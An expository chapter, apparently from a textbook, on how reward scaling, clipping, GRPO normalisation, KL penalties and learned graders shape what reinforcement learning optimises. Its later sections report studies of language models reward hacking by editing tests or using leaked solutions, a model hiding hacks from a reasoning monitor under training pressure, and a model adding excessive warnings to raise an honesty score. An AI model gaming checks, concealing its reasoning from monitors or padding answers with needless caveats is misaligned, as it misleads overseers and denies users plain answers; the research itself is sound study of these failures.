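If a designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number, every policy's return scales by that number, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Learning can still change, because a neural network learns in small steps whose size depends on the size of the rewards. In an actor-critic algorithm, doubling the rewards doubles each action's estimated advantage (how much better it is than the policy's average). This doubles the actor's step unless the designer also halves the learning rate. Rescaling the rewards also leaves the initial value estimates unchanged, which can make them too high or too low. An initial estimate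 of 1 is optimistic if the best return is 0.5 and pessimistic if it is 50.

In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gradually raised the reward scale during training, multiplying each new reward by a factor that typically grew by 2 percent every 100,000 steps. Their agents also learned from a buffer of past experience, where each reward kept its original size. With a buffer of a million steps, the newest rewards were about 22 percent larger than equivalent rewards from the oldest steps, so recent experience had more influence.

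The team scored every agent on the original rewards. This was necessary because after 10 million steps the training rewards were about 7.2 times their original size, so the training return would have risen even if play had not improved. On 30 Atari games, with eight runs each, DQN's average score rose from 219.5 to 244.8 percent of human performance.

The team also trained Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) on eight simulated robot tasks. They scored each method on each task from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best. The average score was 68.6 without inflation, 81.3 with 2 percent inflation and 46.6 with 10 percent. It was 36.8 when the rewards shrank by 2 percent instead. Raising the learning rate on the same schedule gave only 59.2, so larger steps alone don't explain the gain. But this scale magnifies small differences between methods. In the original returns, the average improvement was 5.4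 percent, even with the best inflation rate chosen separately for each task.

The guarantee about optimal policies assumes a constant multiplier, so it doesn't fully cover one that grows. In another test, on a slippery grid, a nearby goal was worth 0.25 and a distant one was worth 1. Without inflation, 19 percent of runs ended with a policy that reached the nearby goal more often than the distant one. With 50 percent inflation, 94 percent did. At that rate, rewards quadruple in about 340,000 steps, so the nearby goal can soon yield as much as the distant one did when the agent last reached it. Reducing exploration more slowly lowered the two figures to 0 and 59 percent. Inflation of up to 10 percent had no clear effect on how often runs ended this way.

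### Adding a constant

As the maze with the pit showed, adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy if the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. Over $T$ steps, a constant $b$ adds

$$b\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = b\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

to the return. If every run has the same length, this is the same for all policies and the ranking doesn't change.

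Even a harmless shift affects exploration, which may be why negative rewards helped in Hungry Thirsty. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) treats a shift as a change in the agent's initial value estimates. In an endless task, adding $b$ to every reward raises every true value by $b/(1-\gamma)$. Starting with estimates of zero is then equivalent to keeping the original rewards and starting with estimates of $-b/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $b = -1$, the equivalent starting estimate is +100, which is very optimistic. A positive shift makes the agent more inclined to repeat what has already worked.

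A fault in how an algorithm handles the end of an episode can look like success if the test task favours it. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, therefore includes two versions of one environment. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that always prolongs episodes does well in the +1 version but badly in the −1 version.

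The constant can also be arbitrary when an algorithm infers rewards from people's choices between equally long stretches of behaviour, because adding a constant to the inferred rewards leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that this constant can still determine whether ending an episode is desirable. One remedy is to model the end as a state in which the agent stays forever with a reward of 0, and to include this state in the data. Subtracting the mean would also shift the rewards, so when Lee and colleagues compared their method with reward normalisation, they only divided rewards by their running standard deviation.

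### Clipping in Atari games

Scores vary greatly between Atari games. DQN therefore clips all rewards to between −1 and +1, which lets it use one learning rate for every game. Castro notes that the agent then can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000.

Suppose a player has time either to pick up two coins worth 1 point each or to open a chest worth 1,000. After clipping, the coins are worth 2 in total and the chest is worth 1, so the best policy for the clipped agent is to take the coins. It scores 2 in the game instead of 1,000, a metric gap of 998 points. Clipping can reverse the order of two sums of rewards even though it never reverses the order of two single rewards. If every reward in a game has the same size, clipping only rescales them and does no harm. Dividing all the rewards in a game by the largest one would always preserve the ranking of the sums, but each coin would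 then be worth 0.001, and the agent might learn very little from it.

The Atari agents in *Reward Inflation* learned only from the sign of each reward, so every gain counted as +1 and every loss as −1 before inflation. They also used $\gamma = 0.99$ and treated a lost life as the end of an episode. The comparison between agents is fair because they all trained under these conditions and were scored on the real game. But the results don't show whether inflation made the agents better at maximising their training objective or happened to move them towards behaviour that earns a higher real score.

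### Right or wrong answers from language models

Developers use an even simpler reward to train language models to solve mathematical and programming problems. The model receives a question $x$ and writes an answer $y$, and a checking program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (Checkers also make mistakes, which the next section discusses.) The policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with adjustable numbers $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. Let $p_x$ be the probability that the model answers question $x$ correctly. A natural performance metric is mean accuracy, the average of $p_x$ over all questions.

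Most of the algorithms have the same form. They sample $M$ answers to a question, give each answer a weight $Z_i$, and change the model's numbers by

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta}{M}\big(Z_1 g_1 + Z_2 g_2 + \dots + Z_M g_M\big), \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the gradient $g_i$ is the direction that makes answer $y_i$ more likely. Researchers call the weights advantages and usually choose them to reduce noise. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the choice also determines the training objective. The algorithm maximises the average of $h(p_x)$ over questions, where $h$ is an increasing function that depends on the weights.

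To see why, let $s$ be the number of right answers among the other $M-1$ samples. Suppose the algorithm gives an answer the weight $b_s$ if it is right and $a_s$ if it is wrong. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, the expected contribution of one answer, for a given $s$, is

$$b_s \sum_{y\ \text{right}} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + a_s \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = (b_s - a_s)\,\nabla_\theta p_x.$$

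The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1, so any increase in the total probability of right answers is matched by an equal decrease in that of wrong answers. Averaging over $s$ gives some function of $p_x$ times $\nabla_\theta p_x$. By the chain rule, this is the gradient of $h(p_x)$, where $h'(t)$ is the average extra weight $b_s - a_s$ that a right answer receives over a wrong one when each of the other answers is right with probability $t$.

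Davis and Recht apply this to three algorithms:

- **REINFORCE**, a basic method from 1992, in its plainest form gives right answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers 0. The slope is 1, so $h(t) = t$, and the algorithm maximises mean accuracy.
- **Rejection sampling** discards the wrong answers and averages the update over the right ones. This means $b_s = M/(s+1)$ and $a_s = 0$. The average works out as $h'(t) = [1-(1-t)^M]/t$, which approaches $1/t$ as $M$ grows, so $h(t)$ is close to $\log t$.
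- **Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)**, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a large group, a right answer gets $(1-t)/\sqrt{t(1-t)}$ and a wrong one gets $-t/\sqrt{t(1-t)}$. The difference is $1/\sqrt{t(1-t)}$, which is the slope of $h(t) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{t}$.

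Suppose there are only two questions. Policy A always solves the first and solves the second with probability 0.5. Policy B solves each with probability 0.76. The last two columns show the average of $h$ over the two questions.

| Algorithm | $h(t)$ | A: 1.0 and 0.5 | B: 0.76 and 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $t$ | 0.750 | 0.760 |
| Rejection sampling, many samples | $\log t$ | −0.347 | −0.274 |
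| GRPO, large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt{t}$ | 2.356 | 2.118 |

Policy B has the higher mean accuracy and the higher average logarithm, but policy A has the higher GRPO objective because the arcsine function is steep near 1. Raising accuracy on one question from 0.76 to 1 adds 1.02, while lowering it on the other from 0.76 to 0.5 subtracts only 0.55.

The result depends on group size. With groups of two, the exact formula for GRPO reduces to $h(t) = t$. With groups of four, policy B still ranks higher, by 1.250 to 1.241. With groups of eight, policy A ranks higher, by 1.575 to 1.548. A designer who enlarges the groups just to reduce noise can therefore change which of these policies scores higher on the training objective.

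Such a conflict can arise only when doing better on some questions means doing worse on others. With only one question, every increasing $h$ ranks policies the same way. If the model can learn to answer every question perfectly, a policy that does so is best under every $h$, though the choice of $h$ may affect how quickly training reaches it. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other $h$ to $h(t) = t$.

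### Arguments for and against normalisation

Others argue for the logarithm because it gives more weight to hard questions. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from pass@k, the probability $1-(1-p)^k$ that at least one of $k$ answers is right. The gradient of $\log p$ equals the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, a third of that of pass@3, and so on. Plain REINFORCE keeps only the first term of this sum, while rejection sampling with $M$ samples keeps the first $M$, as one can check from its slope. The later terms matter most when right answers are rare. With a success rate of 5 percent, the slope is 1 for REINFORCE, 6.7 for rejection sampling with eight samples and 20 for the logarithm.

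GRPO gives extra weight to very hard and very easy problems. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated the effect from success rates measured on 215,608 mathematics problems. Dividing by the standard deviation raised these problems' share of the objective's gradient from 13.9 to 24.7 percent. Subtracting the mean has no such effect because, on average, it only changes the update by a constant factor. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division and so returns to optimising mean accuracy.

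The extra weight can be useful. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial questions, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved on the hardest questions, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. But a group whose answers are all right or all wrong contributes nothing, because there is nothing to compare. They estimate that this happens to 44 percent of groups of eight on the mathematics problems. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as an adaptive step size that is larger where the rewards vary little. This argument concerns how well the algorithm learns, and it can hold even though the division also changes what the algorithm maximises.

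Normalisation can do more damage when the reward isn't binary. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so a model maximises its average reward by reporting honest probabilities.

Suppose an event happens 80 percent of the time and the model samples two predictions, 0.8 and 0.99. The average reward is −0.50 for the first and −0.93 for the second, because an answer of 0.99 is heavily penalised when the event doesn't happen. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation always gives +1 to the prediction with the higher reward and −1 to the other. The prediction of 0.99 gets the higher reward whenever the event happens, so its average score is $0.8 - 0.2 = +0.6$, while the correct prediction averages −0.6. Larger groups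 keep more information about the size of the penalty but still shrink it.

In the team's experiment with artificial data, GRPO drove the predictions to the lowest or highest value available. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.29 with normalisation and 0.04 without. The share of predictions on the right side of 50 percent was nearly the same in both cases, at 67 and 68 percent, so the team would have missed the fault if they had checked only that.

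Normalisation can also shift the probabilities at which training settles when rewards depend on the other answers in the group, as a bonus for variety does. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculated that this shift could be as large as 0.19, and a trained nine-billion-parameter model ended within 0.01 of the predicted values.

### Entropy bonuses and reference models

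Designers often add a term that depends on the policy's probabilities, not on what the policy achieves. The entropy of a policy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, is zero if the policy always makes the same choice and largest if all choices are equally likely. An entropy bonus therefore keeps the agent trying different actions. If there are finitely many actions, the bonus is never negative, so in a task with episodes it also acts as a survival bonus.

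A more general method penalises the policy for departing from a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

which is zero when the two policies are identical. If the reference gives $n$ choices equal probability, the divergence is $\log n - H(\pi)$, so penalising it is the same as adding an entropy bonus. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SAC in this way. For a language model, the reference is often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty discourages the policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward.

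For a single question, the regularised objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. Its optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This follows from rewriting the objective as $J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

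The exponential is never zero, so the regularised optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model might produce, however bad, whereas the best policy for the task reward produces only the best answers. The two agree only if everything the reference model might produce is equally good. Suppose the reference model gives a right and a wrong answer with equal probability. With $\beta = 0.5$, the regularised optimum is right 88 percent of the time, which leaves a metric gap of 12 percentage points. The gap may be worth accepting if the penalty protects against a faulty reward or helps the agent explore.

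With the penalty, multiplying the rewards by a positive constant can also change the optimal policy. Multiplying them by 10 has the same effect on the optimum as dividing $\beta$ by 10, and in this example the optimal policy would then almost never be wrong. SAC has an entropy bonus, so reward scale may have had a second effect in the inflation experiments, although SAC adjusts the strength of the bonus automatically. When Lee and colleagues repeated the robot tests with TD3, which has no such bonus, the gains in final scores were smaller and less consistent.

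### Binary rewards with and without the penalty

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, examines what the KL penalty does when answers are either right or wrong. Without it, a model that always gives the same right answer earns as much reward as one that gives many different right answers, so which model results depends on how training proceeds. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself pushes a model towards a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure.

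With the penalty, there is a single best policy. If the reference model is right with probability $A$, the optimum is right with probability $\mu$, where

$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{A}{1-A}.$$

As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, $\mu$ approaches 1, but the right answers keep the same proportions as in the reference model. Dymetman calls the limit the filtered model, because sampling from the reference model and discarding the wrong answers would also produce it. Of all the policies that are always right, it is the closest to the reference model. A very small penalty thus has a different optimum from no penalty.

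The formula also shows that the same $\beta$ leads to different final success rates for models with different starting rates. With $\beta = 0.5$, a model that starts at 10 percent should reach 45 percent, and one that starts at 50 percent should reach 88 percent. Dymetman recommends choosing the target success rate $\mu$ and calculating $\beta$ from it.

The choice of advantage also changes the strength of the penalty, so when there is a penalty, $h$ matters even for a single question. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the optimum for pass@k with a KL penalty, which has the same exponential form but with an effective $\beta$ that depends on the optimal success rate. For a general $h$, the effective value is $\beta/h'(\mu)$. In the example that starts at 50 percent with $\beta = 0.5$, replacing plain expected reward with GRPO's objective for groups of eight, with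 the same penalty, raises the optimal success rate from 88 to about 99.5 percent.

All of this assumes that the model can represent the optimum. If it can't, training with a weak penalty may produce a policy quite unlike the filtered model. Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is right if its first and last symbols match, as they do in nine of the 27 sequences. He restricted the policy so that the last symbol could depend only on the middle one, so it could not copy the first. The trained policy produced 000, 111 or 222 in 97 percent of cases at $\beta = 0.2$, and 000 alone in 97 percent of cases at $\beta = 0.1$.

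Other policies of the same restricted kind came much closer to the filtered model, but one of the two that Dymetman calculated was right only about 39 percent of the time. In this example, a restricted policy has to give up variety to be accurate. An unrestricted policy could match the filtered model, but training it with a weak penalty still made it collapse onto few answers. Starting from a policy trained with a stronger penalty largely prevented this, so the loss of variety here was mostly due to optimisation.

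Similar losses of variety seem to occur in real language models. After training on right-or-wrong rewards, a model usually beats its base model with one attempt per question (pass@1), but with many attempts the base model often catches up and sometimes overtakes it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) dispute that this shows a loss of reasoning ability, because they argue that with enough attempts a base model reaches many right answers through faulty reasoning. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the final answer were right. On this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. A smaller language model judged the reasoning, and the team checked its reliability by hand.

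## Learned reward models and automatic graders

The comparison of REINFORCE, rejection sampling and GRPO covered only tasks where a program can tell right answers from wrong ones. For many tasks no such program exists. Nobody knows, for example, how to write one that measures whether a summary is fair or whether software does what its users need. People can't judge each of the millions of answers a language model writes during training either, so designers build a grader that scores answers automatically and use its score as a proxy reward.

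### How designers build a grader

One kind of grader is a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict people's judgements. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is the one that Marklund and colleagues applied to stretches of behaviour: the probability of a choice is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference between the two scores. To fit the network, developers adjust its numbers $\phi$ to make $N$ recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

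$$L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\phi(x_i,y_i^+) - \hat r_\phi(x_i,y_i^-)\big),$$

where $x_i$ is a question, $y_i^+$ is the answer that the person chose and $y_i^-$ is the one they rejected. If the network scores one answer 2 points above the other, it predicts that people will choose it 88 percent of the time. The loss for that pair is 0.13 if they do and 2.13 if they don't.

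The recorded choices constrain the scores only for answers like those that people compared. The network also scores other answers, but those scores may have little to do with what anyone would prefer. Even with unlimited data, a reward model can treat a means as an end, as in the three-state example.

Other graders are ordinary programs. For coding tasks, developers run the model's program on software tests, which check its behaviour only on the inputs that somebody thought to include. For mathematics and science, an answer checker compares the final answer with a stored one and ignores the working. The physics checker in *Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) accepts a matching multiple-choice letter, a number within 1 percent of the stored one, or an equivalent formula.

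Designers often add several such scores together, including points for tidy formatting or a deduction for length. The weights determine how much correctness can be traded for these other qualities. If a right answer earns 1 and tidy formatting earns 0.2, a model that is right 60 percent of the time and always tidy averages 0.8, the same as a model that is right 80 percent of the time and never tidy.

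To find out whether a grader is good enough, researchers need another score that the agent never trains on.

### Proxy scores that rise while quality falls

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz et al., 2018) trained agents on rewards learned from people and kept the game's own score for evaluation. One of these agents was the one that waited on a ladder in Montezuma's Revenge. During training, the researchers kept collecting comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour and updating the reward model. They then stopped updating the finished reward models and used them to train new agents from scratch. In some games, the new agents collected plenty of learned reward while playing badly. The earlier comparisons had corrected the reward model in response to the first agent's mistakes, but the new agents made different mistakes after the corrections had stopped.

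Language models have no built-in score, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. This model labelled pairs of answers, and the team fitted smaller proxy models to those labels. They then optimised answers against the proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell, a pattern researchers call reward overoptimisation.

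The team measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The reference score approximately followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers that depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Larger proxy models, and proxies fitted to more comparisons, reached higher reference scores. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning worked much like stopping early: it kept the policy closer to the original but didn't improve the reference score at a given distance.

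As the number of sampled answers grows, the true quality of the top-scoring one can rise and then fall. Suppose a grader ranks all honest answers correctly, but one answer in 1,000 is worthless and exploits a fault in the grader to score higher than any honest answer. A sample of 10 answers has about a 1 percent chance of containing an exploit, so the top-scoring answer is nearly always good. With the same grader, a sample of 5,000 has a more than 99 percent chance of containing one, so the top-scoring answer is nearly always worthless.

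Gao and his co-authors used a model as the reference, so their curves measure how far a proxy's scores depart from another model's scores, and people might have disagreed with both.

### A game with an exact true reward

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, avoided this problem by choosing a task that a program can score exactly. The model receives some numbers and must combine them, using each once, to reach a target. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. The two rewards are

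$$R_{\text{proxy}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the returned test passes}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad R_{\text{true}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the expression solves the original problem}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The model can edit both files, so it can earn the proxy reward by changing the problem or the test. An attempt counts as reward hacking if the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. Training used GRPO on the proxy reward plus a small reward for correct formatting, and the true reward was used only for evaluation.

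The team trained eight small open-weight models directly by reinforcement learning, and two learned to hack. One of these, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up hacking about 60 percent of the time. The other six got better at the arithmetic. A model that solves most problems without hacking still earns less proxy reward than one that always hacks, so these six had not found the best policy for their training objective. The optimisation gap (their failure to maximise the proxy reward) kept them from exploiting the metric gap (the fault in that reward).

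The protection was fragile. Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by training it to imitate a stronger model's solutions. Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these were hacks, which o4-mini sometimes used when it couldn't find an answer. The filter removed failed honest attempts but kept the hacks because it relied on the same faulty proxy.

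After this preparation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked before, hacked in 96.3 percent of its answers at the end of reinforcement learning. The true reward of both this model and Qwen3-8B fell during training, so they gave up correct methods they had already learned. In the two models that hacked without preparation, the true reward levelled off when the hacking began. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked, even after seeing the same examples. The effect of a faulty reward therefore depended on the rest of the learning context.

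To separate the effect of the share of hacks from that of the amount of data, the team trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks. Models trained on the 5 percent sets started hacking latest. In Llama-3.2-3B, the hacking rate eventually reached around 80 percent with all three shares. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 5 percent set led to a rate of about 19 percent, well below the others.

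The habit also spread to ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions to the HumanEval benchmark that passed the visible tests, the share that exploited those tests rose from 3 to 38 percent. These figures are less exact than the arithmetic ones because a language model judged which solutions were exploits, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

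Khalifa and colleagues then tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each reduced hacking to below 20 percent, but their effects on the true reward differed greatly.

| Remedy | What the designer needs | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hacks from the examples | An exact check of every example, once | Reached about 0.78, the highest of all |
| Penalise hacks | A detector that works throughout training | Recovered and kept improving |
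| Forbid tampering in the prompt | Knowledge of the loophole | Settled near 0.4 with mild wording, fell to zero with strict wording |
| Invite hacking in training, then drop the invitation | Knowledge of the loophole | Fell early, then partly recovered |

The prompts stopped the hacking faster than the penalties did, so a designer who watched only the hacking rate might have preferred them.

Under the penalty, a hack received a reward of $1-p$ instead of 1, with $p$ at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Larger penalties worked better, but even at $p = 0.75$ a hack receives 0.25 and an honest failure receives 0, so the best policy for this reward still hacks whenever it can't solve the problem. GRPO's normalisation makes this worse, because a single hack in a group of honest failures gets the same weight whether its reward is 0.25 or 1. Setting $p = 1$ would turn the proxy into the true reward. A detector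 is easy to build in this game because every hack changes something in the files that an honest solution does not.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A grader can judge every answer correctly and still reward the wrong skill. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics and programming problems whose prompts leaked the solution in disguised form. The answer checker worked correctly, but a model could satisfy it by using the leak. A third task used multiple-choice logic questions with no leak, which a model could get right by guessing. They plotted accuracy for the mathematics and logic tasks, and in both, training accuracy rose steeply while test accuracy stalled or fluctuated.

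For mathematics and programming, the team measured true accuracy by replacing the leaked solution with a wrong one. A problem counted as solved only if the model got it right with both versions of the prompt. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in percent.

| Training | Maths, with leak | Maths, true | Programming, with leak | Programming, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early | 42.0 | 30.5 | 49.5 | 19.6 |
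| Continued with leaks | 67.9 | 5.7 | 81.9 | 16.2 |
| Stopped early, then continued on filtered solutions | 45.7 | 37.1 | 32.8 | 23.3 |
| No leaks at any point | – | 48.4 | – | 36.5 |

In mathematics, continued training raised the score with the leak present by 26 points but lowered true accuracy by 25 points. Choosing between the two models by training accuracy would have favored the one with very low true accuracy.

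The team's detection method selected the filtered solutions. For each solution, it calculates how training on that solution would change the model's parameters and compresses the result into a short list of numbers called a "gradient fingerprint". An algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two groups, and a strong language model, standing in for a human expert, inspects 16 solutions from each to decide which group contains the honest solutions. Of the mathematics solutions that passed this filter, 88 percent were right with both versions of the prompt, compared with 71 percent for an earlier method. The sorting works less well when more than 90 percent of the solutions are hacks, because the algorithm tends to form groups of similar size.

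On the logic questions, accuracy was 45.6 percent at the early stop and 44.3 percent after further training. Continuing from the early stop on filtered solutions raised it to 53.5 percent. Training on randomly chosen correct solutions instead gave 48.3 percent, so about a third of the gain came from the extra round of training rather than the filter. These scores include lucky guesses, so they are a weaker measure of reasoning than the test with altered leaks.

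### Marks for format

On physics olympiad problems, Yang compared a plain right-or-wrong reward with the weighted sum

$$r_{\text{dense}} = \operatorname{clip}\big(r_{\text{answer}} + r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{units}} + r_{\text{symbols}} + r_{\text{conservation}},\; -1,\; 1\big),$$

which added terms for formatting, consistent units, well-formed symbols and respect for conservation laws. After the same number of training steps, the plain reward did better on three of four open-ended benchmarks, by up to 8.9 percentage points, and tied on the fourth.

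Yang's explanation is that the extra terms matter only when they change the order of answers within the groups the algorithm learns from, which they do mostly among wrong answers. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are wrong and half of them are tidy. The algorithm learns nothing from the plain reward. If tidy answers get an extra 0.2, normalisation gives them a weight of +1 and the others −1, exactly as if the tidy answers had been right. But the experiment added all four terms together, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from formatting alone.

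The plain reward was not sparse for Yang's model, because the model could already solve some of the problems and the training procedure left out those it always or never solved. In the robot-arm tests, a reward for success alone was sparse and did worst. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

Rewarding a good quality can still encourage unwanted behavior. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón*, a Spanish news article, describes a case at Anthropic in February 2026. A model in training had learned to add excessive warnings and qualifications because they raised its score on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the training environment.

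### A monitor inside the feedback

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the feedback put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Hacking-related wording in the reasoning fell by 61 percent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the feedback had no access to the reasoning, the frequency of hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the fall.

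The 61 percent figure refers to wording, so it overstates the decline in open hacking. The share of hacks that the model mentioned fell only from 88.8 to 63.6 percent. If the features of the solutions are a reasonable indicator of how often the model hacked, mentioned hacks became about 10 percent less common and unmentioned hacks about four times as common.

As long as the feedback doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, a drop in wording about hacking is good evidence that the model is hacking less. Once that wording affects the reward, the model can improve its score either by hacking less or by writing about hacking less. Both lower the monitor's reading in the same way, so the reading can no longer be used to tell which one happened.

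The same thing happens, less dramatically, to any score that a designer uses for selection. Suppose a grader's score is the quality of an answer plus an unrelated error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers has an average score of about 2.5 but an average quality of only 1.25. The other half of the score is error, because choosing the highest score favours answers that the grader overrates. A new grader whose errors are unrelated to the first grader's would correctly give the chosen answers an average of 1.25, but one that shares those errors would overrate them again.

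*Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, reports that Google's policy is to avoid training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. This keeps the monitors useful for measurement, although other rewards can still indirectly affect how a model writes its reasoning.

A grader that is independent of the training signal can still be inaccurate. Yang trained a model on a checking program's verdicts but used a separate, more lenient language model to judge the answers for the main results. Replacing this judge with another changed scores by up to 37 points and could reverse the ranking of different models. Under both judges, the trained model still scored higher than it had before training, so the finding that training helped is more reliable than any single score.

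### Whether a fixed proxy must lead to catastrophe

The failures so far cost accuracy or wasted a training run. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by the three researchers who studied the conflation of means and ends, concerns a far more capable agent. They accept that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, and that designers can usually correct a particular fault once they have seen it. Their worry is that there are too many possible faults to exclude in advance. The argument rests on these assumptions:

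- The proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, and the designer fixes it in advance.
- The agent knows its environment and finds the policy that maximises the proxy.
- An agent that knows nothing does little harm. In the paper's example, an untrained robot simply falls over. The best that such an agent can expect is a true reward of $V_0$.
- Perfectly maximising an arbitrary reward is much worse, because a superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to suit it. The best expected true reward from doing so is $\overline V$, which is close to zero, with a standard deviation of $\overline\sigma$.
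- The values of different outcomes are statistically independent of each other and of what the agent can bring about.

The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between these two baselines. Its main theorem is that a proxy can avoid catastrophe, on average, only if

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\overline V + \overline\sigma/2)\big).$$

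The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy $\hat r$ contains about the designer's real preferences $r^*$. $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. Each outcome has some chance of being attainable by a capable agent, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest of these chances.

The KL term reflects how much information it takes to identify a safe outcome. But that outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy also has to rank safe alternatives highly. The factor $1/p_{\text{att}}$ is roughly the number of alternatives needed.

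For example, if $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2 = 0.001$, the KL term is about 4 bits. If the outcome most likely to be attainable has a one-in-a-billion chance of being so, the proxy needs at least about 4 billion bits. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least about 4 billion comparisons. If the chance is one in ten, the bound is only about 40 bits. The paper discusses a coding agent whose outcomes are complete records of future events, each perhaps terabytes long and very unlikely to be attainable. It concludes that the requirement is prohibitive in this case.

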